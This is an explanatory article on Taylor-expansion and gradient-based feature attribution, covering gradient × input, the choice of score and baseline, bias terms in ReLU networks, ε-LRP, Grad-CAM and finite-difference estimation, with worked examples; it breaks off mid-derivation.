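# Taylor-expansion and gradient-based attribution of a model's prediction to its input features

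## Predictions, feature contributions and Taylor's theorem

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a trained model. The model turns a list of measurements, its input features, into a single number, and an attribution method assigns each feature a share of that number. Many methods do this by approximating the model near the input being explained with a Taylor polynomial, a sum of simple terms built from the model's derivatives. They treat each term as a contribution from the feature or features that appear in it.

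Credit scoring shows why people want these shares. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing too low. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation good enough to let them understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

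Suppose a lender's model scores applicants using three features: annual income, outstanding debt and months since the last missed payment. It gives one applicant 580 points and a typical applicant 640. The first applicant's score is written f(x), where x = (x1, …, xd) is the list of that applicant's d feature values. In other settings, the score may be a predicted price, a class probability or a logit, which is the raw output for a class before the model converts it into a probability. The typical applicant is the baseline b, the reference input for the comparison. The quantity to explain is the gap f(x) − f(b), here −60 points.

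The analyst chooses the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the common options as a vector of zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Changing the baseline changes the gap to be explained. If the baseline were the best-rated applicant on file, the score of 580 might be 250 points lower than the baseline score, and debt's share of the gap would change too.

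### Sensitivity and contribution

The applicant could ask two questions about the debt. The first is whether the score would rise if the debt were slightly smaller. This is a question about sensitivity, which the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures as the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient, ∇f(x), is the list of all d partial derivatives at x. The second question is how many of the 60 missing points are attributable to the debt, which is a question about contribution.

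The answers can differ greatly. Suppose the debt is so large that the model's output has flattened out, which is called saturation, and another hundred euros either way changes nothing. The sensitivity is then close to zero, although the debt may account for most of the shortfall. The reverse can happen with income. If the applicant earns exactly what the typical applicant earns, income contributes nothing to the shortfall, even if a raise would change the score sharply.

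Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, use the example of the function sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point (0, 0), where its value is 1. The derivative is 1 with respect to X1 and 0 with respect to X2, so the output is sensitive only to X1. But sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1, so the whole output comes from X2. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input (points per euro), whereas contribution is measured in units of output (points). The example credits X2 with the full value of the cosine term, but this depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 0), it coincides with the input and both contributions are zero. If the baseline is (0, π/2), X2 gets the full 1.

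Both questions arise in credit law. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the court in the Austrian case suggested it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. That is close to sensitivity, though the change needed to turn a refusal into an acceptance may be large, and a derivative is only reliable for small changes. American lenders must answer something closer to the contribution question. When they refuse credit based on a credit score, they must disclose the key factors that lowered it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

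Papers use "local" and "global" in different senses, which can confuse readers. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) calls attributions "local" if they measure sensitivity and "global" if they measure the change in the function's value, and notes that multiplying a local attribution by the input gives an estimate of the global one. Most other authors call any explanation of a single prediction local, and reserve "global" for statements about the whole model.

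Researchers also disagree about which quantity users need. SHAP is a popular method based on Shapley values, where a feature's value is its marginal effect on the score, averaged over all orders of adding the features. *VARSHAP* (2025) criticises SHAP because its attributions depend on the wider data and may reflect average effects when a user wants to know how the model behaves around one input. For example, a patient may respond to a risk factor differently from the general population. Part of this complaint is arguably a preference for asking about sensitivity rather than contribution. A contribution has to be relative to something, and a population average is a natural thing to compare a loan applicant with.

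A first-order Taylor term combines the two ideas by multiplying a derivative by a difference from a reference value. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, point out that the term is large only if the model is sensitive to the feature and the feature differs from its reference value. They illustrate this with a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample with a low predicted strength, the low cement content and below-average age contributed negatively, and a high quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them.

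An attribution is complete if its contributions add up to f(x) − f(b). Some authors call this property local accuracy or efficiency. For the loan applicant, contributions of 0 points for income, −45 for debt and −15 for the missed payment would be complete. Completeness is attractive but weak, because it constrains only the total. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) constructs a rule that splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. If a score of 10 is made up of +30 from income and −20 from debt, the rule assigns 6 to income and 4 to debt. These add up to 10, but they make the debt appear to have raised the score.

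A contribution is also not a causal effect. An applicant who pays off a loan may change other entries in the file at the same time, and the attribution does not account for those changes. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which analysts rarely state.

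### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a model a black box for two different reasons, and the difference determines which calculations are possible.

Sometimes an outsider can submit an input and see the score but has no access to the model's weights or internal derivatives. Firms often keep credit models hidden in this way as trade secrets. The Austrian judgment limits this secrecy. According to a commentary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss site on banking law, a firm cannot use secrecy to justify telling the customer nothing, and it must give the allegedly protected material to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

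In the other sense, a model is a black box when nobody can follow how its weights lead to the result, even if the weights are public. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the term this way, for a classifier that predicts well on unseen data but provides no reason for any particular label. Publishing such a model's weights would do little to help a rejected applicant. According to SCL, the EU court similarly found that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

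For a differentiable model with visible weights, software can compute the gradient by back-propagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network. For a hidden model, the analyst has to estimate the gradient from queries, which are evaluations of the model on chosen inputs. The simplest estimate is a finite difference, the change in score divided by the small change in one feature that produced it. Methods that need only inputs and outputs are called model-agnostic.

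### Taylor's theorem in several variables

Taylor's theorem relates a function's value at one point to its derivatives at another, called the expansion point, a. In attribution, a may be the input x, the baseline b or some third point, and this choice can substantially affect the attributions.

Suppose that f has continuous partial derivatives up to third order on an open region that contains a, x and the straight segment between them. Write h = x − a, so that hᵢ is the distance between the two points along feature i. Then, following the general statement in Millersville University's *Taylor Series for Functions of Several Variables* (2020),

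f(x) = f(a) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(a) · hᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)(a) · hᵢ · hⱼ + R

where each sum runs over all d features, and

R = (1/6) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ (∂³f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ∂xₖ)(z) · hᵢ · hⱼ · hₖ

for some point z on the segment between a and x.

The first sum has one term per feature, equal to the slope at a times the distance moved. The double sum contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. They form the d × d Hessian matrix H(a), so the polynomial can be written as f(a) + ∇f(a)·h + ½ hᵀH(a)h, as in the University of Sydney's *Taylor Polynomials*. The diagonal entries (i = j) produce independent terms, which involve a single feature, and the off-diagonal entries produce interaction terms, which involve two. Each pair of features appears twice in the double sum, as (i, j) and (j, i), which cancels the factor ½.

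The remainder R is the difference between the true score and the polynomial. The theorem guarantees that a suitable z exists but does not give its location, so one cannot simply compute R. Bounding R requires a limit on the size of the third derivatives along the segment.

An example from the Millersville notes shows how the error of a Taylor approximation can grow with distance from the expansion point. At (6, 4), the function f(x, y) = x√y has the value 12 and slopes of 2 in x and 3/2 in y. For f(5.9, 4.1), the first-order terms are 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2 and 1.5 × 0.1 = +0.15, which gives an estimate of 11.95. The true value is about 11.9466, and adding the second-order terms reproduces it to four decimals. At (1, 9), the true value is 3, but the same expansion gives a first-order estimate of 9.5 and a second-order estimate of about 0.9.

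Taylor's theorem gives its strongest guarantees over short distances, but a useful baseline for attribution is seldom close to the input. A typical applicant may differ from a rejected one by thousands of euros, and a blank image differs from a photograph in almost every pixel.

The smoothness condition can fail too. Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The resulting function is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Inside a piece every second derivative is zero, and at a crease the gradient jumps. Samek and colleagues note that in the worst case the number of jumps grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

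### Early work, 2009 to 2015

Baehrens and colleagues released their paper in December 2009 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010. They argued that most earlier methods identified features that mattered across a whole dataset, and that only decision trees gave reasons for individual cases. For two-class problems, they proposed explaining a prediction with the gradient of the predicted class probability at the input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a smooth model to the labels and used its gradient.

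For their main test, they trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds. Nine of ten known harmful substructures had mostly positive gradients, and all five known protective ones had negative gradients. The method also picked up an exception. Epoxides generally make a compound mutagenic, but not when the compound is a steroid, and the epoxide gradients for steroids were just below zero. This agreement with textbook chemistry is encouraging, but the comparison cannot test the explanation separately from the classifier.

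The paper acknowledged that the gradient can fail at the centre of a cluster of similar examples. The class probability can peak there, which makes the gradient zero for every feature, including the one that decides the class. The paper proposed using the Hessian instead, whose leading eigenvector gives the most influential direction but not its sign. The Hessian also fails where the probability is flat over a whole region.

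Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image recognition and made the link to Taylor's theorem explicit. They reasoned that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear model measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion around a given image is linear, with the gradient as its weights. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (the largest of the three for a colour image) and takes a single backward pass to compute. They used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition competition and got 46.4% of the test images wrong. The winner's error was 29.9%, but that system was trained on marked object positions, while theirs was trained only on image labels. The maps therefore clearly carry information about where the object is, but they still measure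 sensitivity, and taking absolute values discards the derivative's sign.

Bach and colleagues objected in 2015 to using such maps as explanations of the score. The gradient at x, they pointed out, has no direct relationship to the value f(x). It points uphill towards a nearby peak, which may lie well inside the same class, when the thing to explain is what separates the input from the point of maximum uncertainty. Their Taylor-type decomposition therefore moves the expansion point to a nearby root x0, an input with f(x0) = 0 on the boundary between the classes. The constant term drops out, leaving

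f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x0) · (xᵢ − x0ᵢ).

Each term is now a contribution in units of the score, but this requires finding a root x0. Bach and colleagues suggested drawing a line from x to an example with the opposite prediction and finding where the score crosses zero. Samek and colleagues warn that for deep networks the nearest root may be an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original to a person but has a drastically different score. The difference x − x0, and any explanation based on it, is then close to noise.

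### A function small enough to check by hand

The disagreement over where to take the derivatives does not need a deep network to show itself. Two features are enough:

f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x1² + 2·x1·x2

Let the input be (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The score is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 and the baseline score is 0, so a complete attribution has to distribute 14 points between x1 and x2.

The function's three terms are the terms of its Taylor expansion at the baseline. The first two are independent terms in x1. The third is an interaction term, which contributes 4 points at the input and is zero if either feature is zero. Every third derivative is zero, so R = 0 and the second-order polynomial is exact from any expansion point. A first-order polynomial is not exact, and its error depends on where the gradient is taken. This also applies to gradient × input, the common shortcut that multiplies each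 slope at x by the feature's value and so assumes a baseline of zero.

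## Computing first-order contributions from a model's gradient

If the model is differentiable and its weights are available, computing first-order contributions takes six steps:

1. Choose the score f to explain, such as the logit for one class.
2. Choose the baseline b.
3. Choose the expansion point a, the input at which to measure the slopes.
4. Compute the gradient ∇f(a) by back-propagation.
5. Multiply each partial derivative by that feature's difference from the baseline. The contribution of feature i is cᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)(a) · (xᵢ − bᵢ).
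6. Add up the contributions and compare the total with the actual gap, f(x) − f(b).

The formula in step 5 comes from Taylor's theorem, whether one expands at the baseline or at the input. Expanding at the baseline approximates the input's score as f(x) ≈ f(b) + ∇f(b)·(x − b). Expanding at the input approximates the baseline's score as f(b) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(b − x), and rearranging gives f(x) − f(b) ≈ ∇f(x)·(x − b). *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) expands at the input and rewrites fourteen attribution methods as different ways of dividing up the resulting Taylor terms.

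The best-known special case is gradient × input, cᵢ = xᵢ · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x). Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Sarpong and Commey call it a term of the expansion around the origin, but that expansion would use the gradient at zero instead of the gradient at x, and the two can differ greatly.

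### The running example from both ends

The earlier example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x1² + 2·x1·x2 with the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), can be written as f = x1 · u, where u = 3 + x1 + 2·x2. In back-propagation, the forward pass computes and stores u = 7 and then f = 14. The backward pass starts at f and computes the slope of f with respect to u, which is x1 = 2. Feature x2 affects f only through u, and u changes at a rate of 2 with respect to x2, so the slope of f with respect to x2 is 2 × 2 = 4. Feature x1 affects f directly, at a rate of u = 7, and through u, at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2, so its slope is 7 + 2 = 9.

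| Expansion point | Slopes for x1, x2 | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Sum | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 1) | 9, 4 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 14 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 3, 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

Both answers come from applying the procedure correctly, but gradient × input is 8 points too high and the expansion at the baseline is 8 points too low. The linear term 3·x1 contributes 6 in both. The squared term x1² is worth 4 points at the input, but its slope there is also 4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 8. The interaction term 2·x1·x2 is also worth 4 points, but gradient × input gives 4 to x1 and another 4 to x2. Gradient × input therefore counts both second-order terms twice, while the expansion at the baseline leaves them out because their slopes there are zero. In general, gradient × input multiplies a polynomial term of degree k by k.

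The choice of expansion point also affects how well the explanation reflects an individual case. Slopes measured at a fixed baseline are the same for everyone. A lender using them would in effect explain every decision with one linear formula, in which each euro of debt always lowers the score by the same number of points. Slopes measured at the input reflect the applicant's own position (debt may lower the score more when income is low), but the calculation then assumes that they stay the same all the way back to the baseline. Other methods use a third point, such as a root point, or average the gradient along a path.

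Step 6 is easy to skip, but it reveals mismatches such as contributions that add up to 22 when the score is 14. It requires one extra evaluation of the model, at the baseline. Even when the totals match, the contributions of individual features may be wrong, because their errors can cancel out.

One forward and one backward pass give all the partial derivatives, however many features there are. Estimating the same gradient by finite differences would take at least one extra query per input value, or at least 150,528 extra queries for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

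### Choosing the score

A model that predicts a price or a credit score usually has only one number to explain, but a classifier has several, so the analyst must first choose a class. It need not be the correct one. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) explains the class the network predicted, even when the prediction was wrong. When a network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the explanation highlighted the shark's tail, which suggests where the confusion came from.

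The analyst then has to choose between the class's logit and its probability. Most classifiers turn logits z1, …, zn into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the two gradients are related. For any feature x,

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂x).

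The bracket is the difference between the slope of the chosen logit and the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. A feature that raises every logit equally therefore contributes nothing to the probability, however much it contributes to the chosen logit.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and two features, fur and pointed ears. Fur adds 3 to both logits, and pointed ears add 1 to the cat logit only. Both features equal 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. The table shows the contributions at the input for four possible scores. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

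| Score | Fur | Ears | Sum | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Cat probability | 0 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| Log of cat probability | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| Log-odds of cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the logit's contributions, fur appears to be the main reason the model chose "cat", even though fur does not help separate cats from dogs. Lerma and Lucas raise a related concern about logits. Adding the same quantity to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two training runs could produce models that make identical predictions but have very different logit gradients.

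Probabilities also have a drawback, because they flatten out when the model is confident. If pointed ears added 10 to the cat logit instead of 1, the probability of "cat" would rise from 0.5 to 0.99995, but the first-order contribution of the ears would be only 0.00045. Cai gives the example of a picture of an axolotl, which the network classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The heatmap based on the logit highlighted the animal, but the one based on the probability did not. The logit worked less well for a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, where its heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog and the probability heatmap did not.

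Researchers have proposed several compromises. Shrikumar and colleagues use the logits after subtracting from each weight its average over all classes. This leaves the softmax output unchanged and gives zero to any feature that contributes equally to every class. In the example, fur would get 0 and ears 0.5. Cai adds the logit to the logarithm of the probability, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. But this only reduces the problem with shared features, because fur would still get 3 and ears about 1.27.

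The log-odds seem the better default. Their gradient is the gradient of the chosen logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the competing logits, so effects shared by all the logits cancel, and the gradient does not shrink merely because the model is confident. Samek and colleagues give the example of a picture containing a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles contributed positively to the raw class score for "passenger car", but the locomotive contributed negatively to the log-odds, as one would expect of evidence for a rival class. For a model with a single sigmoid output, such as many models of loan default, the logit already is the log-odds, so there is no need to choose between them.

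Experiments have not settled the choice between logits and probabilities. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM (which applies the first-order calculation at a hidden layer). They expect methods that average gradients along a path to do better with probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse, with the Grad-CAM family performing better with probabilities and the path-based methods with logits. Results for simpler gradient methods varied considerably depending on which score was used. Anyone publishing an attribution should at least state which score it explains.

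### Units, scaling and the baseline

A raw gradient depends on the units of each feature. Suppose an applicant earns €20,000, the typical income is €40,000, and each extra euro near the applicant's income adds 0.002 points to the credit score. The contribution of income is the gradient times the difference from the typical income, or 0.002 × (−20,000) = −40 points. If the lender records income in thousands of euros, the gradient becomes 2 and the difference becomes −20, so the contribution is still −40 points.

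Ranking features by their gradients can therefore be misleading even in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two investments whose combined value after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The second has the larger gradient, but if $100,000 is invested in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000.

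This protection covers only changes of scale. If the lender feeds the logarithm of income into the model instead, the slope at the applicant's income becomes 0.002 × 20,000 = 40 points per unit of log income. The difference from the baseline is ln(20,000/40,000) ≈ −0.69, so the contribution shrinks to about −28 points. The model gives the same scores as before, but the contribution changes because the first-order formula now assumes that the score is linear in log income rather than in income.

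Moving a feature's zero point also matters, at least for gradient × input, because the method uses zero as its baseline. Many analysts standardise their data by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gradient × input then compares an applicant with the average applicant, whereas on raw data it compares them with someone who has no income, no debt and an age of zero.

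In the running example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) makes the baseline score 6 and the gap to explain 8. The slopes at the input are still 9 and 4, but the contributions are now 9 and 0, because x2 has the same value in the input and the baseline.

For example, in an image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a black baseline makes the difference xᵢ − bᵢ zero for every black pixel, so the pixel's contribution is zero however steep the slope. In a photograph of a black cat on a pale sofa, the sofa can receive a nonzero contribution but the blackest parts of the cat cannot. Deng and colleagues describe this as a bias towards white pixels, which can be as much as 255 units from the baseline.

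Gradient × input attributes nothing to an input of zero, and standard preprocessing only changes which colour zero represents. Software usually subtracts the training mean from pixel values before passing them to an image classifier, so zero represents that mean instead of black. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey. Gradient × input therefore attributes nothing to pixels of that grey.

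Deng and colleagues recommend baselines that differ from the input by similar amounts in every feature. Adding the same constant to every pixel would achieve this, but they point out that it usually changes the model's output very little, which leaves little to explain. They also suggest drawing small random differences and averaging over many such baselines, which removes the bias towards white pixels and keeps the baselines close to the input. However, with a baseline very close to the input, the method arguably moves back towards measuring the model's sensitivity to each feature rather than the feature's contribution.

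Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes attribution maps for images look sharper than plain gradients, which was an early reason to use this method. Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself. For example, a crisp outline of a dog in the map may only reproduce the outline in the photograph.

A zero baseline causes a different problem for DNA sequences. Models usually represent each position by four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. Gradient × input therefore gives the derivative for the letter present. The baseline is a sequence with no letters, which does not exist in nature. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise 200-letter sequences containing both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the example they show, gradient × input missed GATA, while their method,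 DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT uses differences from a reference instead of derivatives, and they designed it for cases where a feature matters even though its derivative is near zero.

### ReLU networks and the bias part

A first-order expansion can be exact for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A unit is on when its input is positive, and inputs that switch on the same set of units form a region. Within a region, the network is a linear function, w·x + c, with constant gradient w. The dot product of w and the change in input therefore gives the exact change in score between any two inputs in the same region.

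Here is a small network with two hidden units:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 3·ReLU(x2 − x1 − 1) + 1.

At the input (2, 1), the first unit has the value 2 and the second is off, so the score is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Near this point the function is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1, so increasing x1 by 0.1 raises the score by exactly 0.2. Gradient × input gives 4 to x1 and 2 to x2. These add up to 6 rather than 5 because they leave out the region's constant c, which is −1.

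Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that this constant always comes from the network's biases, the fixed numbers that its units add to their weighted inputs. For any ReLU network with biases β1, …, β_m,

f(x) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ + Σⱼ (∂f/∂βⱼ) · βⱼ.

The second sum is the bias part. In the small network, the first unit's bias of −1 is multiplied by a weight of 2 at the output, so it contributes −2. The second unit is off and contributes nothing, and the output bias contributes 1, so the bias part totals −1.

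If all the biases are zero, the bias part disappears and gradient × input adds up exactly to the score. Shrinking the input of such a network towards zero along a straight line never switches a unit on or off, so the gradient stays the same and the output shrinks in proportion to the input. This is an exception to Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient × input is complete only for linear models, because a network without biases can still be highly non-linear in other directions.

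Most real networks have biases, and they can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret also count the running averages stored by batch normalisation, a common technique for rescaling values inside a network, and report that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Gradient × input omits the contributions of all these biases. For example, changing the output bias in the small network from 1 to 100 would raise every score by 99 but leave every attribution the same.

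Ignoring the constant is harmless when explaining the difference f(x) − f(b) if the baseline b lies in the same region as the input x, because the constant appears in both scores and cancels. Usually the baseline lies in a different region. In the small network, both hidden units are off at (0, 0) and the score there is 1, so the true difference is 4, while the first-order estimate is 6. On the straight line from (2, 1) to (0, 0), the first unit switches off two-thirds of the way along. The score stays at 1 from then on, but the first-order estimate keeps falling to −1.

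Srinivas and Fleuret prove that if the bias part is shared among the d features, the attributions cannot in general both recover the score and depend only on the linear function that applies in the region, because that function has d + 1 parameters. They instead give the biases their own attributions, alongside those of the input features. In a convolutional network, which processes an image with small filters that slide across it, these bias terms have positions and can be drawn as maps.

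FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each map before adding the maps into one heatmap, so the heatmap's values no longer sum exactly to the model's output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the implementation also drops the biases of the fully connected layer. FullGrad is therefore complete only for the underlying terms, not for the heatmap that users see.

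### Why ε-LRP gives the same answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, does not mention gradients. It starts with the score at the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. In the ε version of the rule, unit i receives from unit j the amount

Rᵢ₍ⱼ₎ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ,

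where aᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection, Rⱼ is the share held by unit j, and zⱼ is the total input to unit j including its bias. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero.

With ε close to zero, the rule first divides the small network's output score of 5. The first hidden unit supplied 4 of this and the bias supplied 1, so the unit receives 4/5 × 5 = 4. The rule then divides the unit's 4 among its inputs, which totaled 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Feature x1 supplied 2, so it receives 2/2 × 4 = 4, and x2 supplied 1, so it receives 1/2 × 4 = 2. Gradient × input gave the same contributions.

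The result holds in general because each unit's value cancels. When a ReLU is on, its output equals its total input, so dividing by the input and multiplying by the output leaves only the weight. When it is off, it passes nothing back. The chain rule does the same, since the slope of a ReLU is 1 when on and 0 when off. Ancona and colleagues prove the result for networks whose only non-linear units are ReLUs, assuming that every layer uses the ε rule, that ε is negligible, and that the bias is included in the denominator.

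Sarpong and Commey write that the equivalence fails when a network has biases, but it holds in the example above, which has three. The biases break conservation instead, so 5 points at the output become 6 at the inputs. The disagreement may come from differences between versions of LRP. If the denominators left the biases out, x1 would get 3.33 and x2 would get 1.67, which adds up to 5 but no longer matches the gradient.

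With other activation functions, ε-LRP replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so this ratio can become very large for inputs near zero. At an input of 0.1, for example, the ratio is about 5.25, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid units.

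*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) used this equivalence to compare DeepLIFT with gradient × input instead of LRP, because gradient × input was easy to run on graphics processors and the paper's authors knew of no LRP implementation that was. Since the two methods are the same calculation on a ReLU network under these conditions, agreement between their heatmaps does not independently confirm either one.

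### Grad-CAM and expansions at a hidden layer

The features in a first-order expansion do not have to be the model's inputs. Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining image classifiers, uses the values in a late layer of a convolutional network. Such a layer consists of many feature maps, each a coarse grid showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, averages it over each map to get one weight αₖ per map, and forms the heatmap

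L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ),

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Deng and colleagues relate Grad-CAM to Taylor's theorem. If the score f depends on the feature maps only through their averages F₁, …, F_K, then the total Grad-CAM assigns to map k, before the final ReLU, is (∂f/∂Fₖ) · Fₖ. This is again gradient × input, with the averages as features and an all-zero baseline.

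Cai reaches a similar result by treating each position in the grid as a player in a cooperative game. In a first-order expansion, adding a position changes the score by the same amount whichever positions are already included, so its Shapley value is its first-order term. HiResCAM, from *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), computes exactly these terms by multiplying the gradient and the activation cell by cell.

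Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map before multiplying it by the activations, which can erase information. Suppose a single feature map has two cells, with values 4 and 1, and the score is the first minus the second. The score is 3, and multiplying gradient by activation in each cell gives 4 and −1. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM assigns zero to both cells. Cai defends averaging on the grounds that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while activations preserve the layout of the image more reliably. If the network averages each map immediately after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same in every cell, so Grad-CAM and the cell-by-cell product agree.

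Even HiResCAM explains only the part of the network above the chosen layer. It shows which cells of that layer's grid mattered, and mapping them onto the image requires assuming that each cell corresponds to the patch beneath it. The final ReLU also sets negative contributions to zero, so the heatmap's values need not sum to the model's output.

These methods remain in use largely because they need little computation. Cai compared attribution methods on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, using eight convolutional networks and four sizes of Swin Transformer, an attention-based image model. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, Grad-CAM took 30 minutes, while ScoreCAM, which avoids gradients by running the network once for each feature map, took more than 32 hours. On average drop, a measure of how much confidence the network loses when it receives only the highlighted parts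 of the image, Grad-CAM scored 13.8% for ResNet-50, against 67.4% for maps combined with random weights. The gradient therefore carries information about which regions the network relies on, though a random map is easy to beat.

Transformers make first-order attribution harder to justify. Attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Samek and colleagues observe that networks with such products are no longer piecewise linear, so the exact results for ReLU networks do not carry over. Products also made gradient × input count 4 points twice in the running example. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey name two other methods as the standard choices for transformers: attention rollout, which combines the attention weights across layers, and an extension of LRP that adds rules for passing relevance through attention.

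## Estimating the gradient by querying the model

An analyst without access to the model's weights has to estimate the slopes from queries. The rest of the first-order procedure stays the same, but comparing the total with the actual gap can also reveal errors in the slopes.

### Finite differences

The forward difference for feature i raises that feature by a small step h, keeps the others fixed, and divides the change in score by h:

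gᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The centred difference takes a step in each direction:

gᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

For d features, forward differences need d + 1 queries, because they all share the query at x. Centred differences need 2d.

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x1² + 2·x1·x2, the slope for x1 at (2, 1) is 9. With h = 0.1, querying the model gives f(2, 1) = 14, f(2.1, 1) = 14.91 and f(1.9, 1) = 13.11. The forward difference is (14.91 − 14)/0.1 = 9.1, which is slightly too high because the function curves upwards. The centred difference is (14.91 − 13.11)/0.2, which is exactly 9 because the curvature raises both values by the same amount and cancels in the subtraction.

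A credit model with 20 features therefore needs 21 or 40 queries, which is rarely a problem, but a large image can need hundreds of thousands. An analyst can use fewer queries by changing all the pixels in a patch together, but then gets one slope per patch instead of one per pixel.

### Choosing the step

In exact arithmetic, a smaller step gives a better estimate, but real interfaces round their outputs. Suppose an interface reports probabilities to four decimals and the true slope is 0.3. With h = 0.0001, the two true probabilities differ by 0.00006, so the reported ones differ by either 0 or 0.0001. The estimated slope is therefore either 0 or 0.5.

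Taylor's theorem shows how to balance rounding against curvature. Treat f as a function of one feature, and suppose its third derivative never exceeds M in absolute value near x. Then

f(x + h) = f(x) + f′(x)·h + ½·f″(x)·h² + (at most M·h³/6)

f(x − h) = f(x) − f′(x)·h + ½·f″(x)·h² + (at most M·h³/6),

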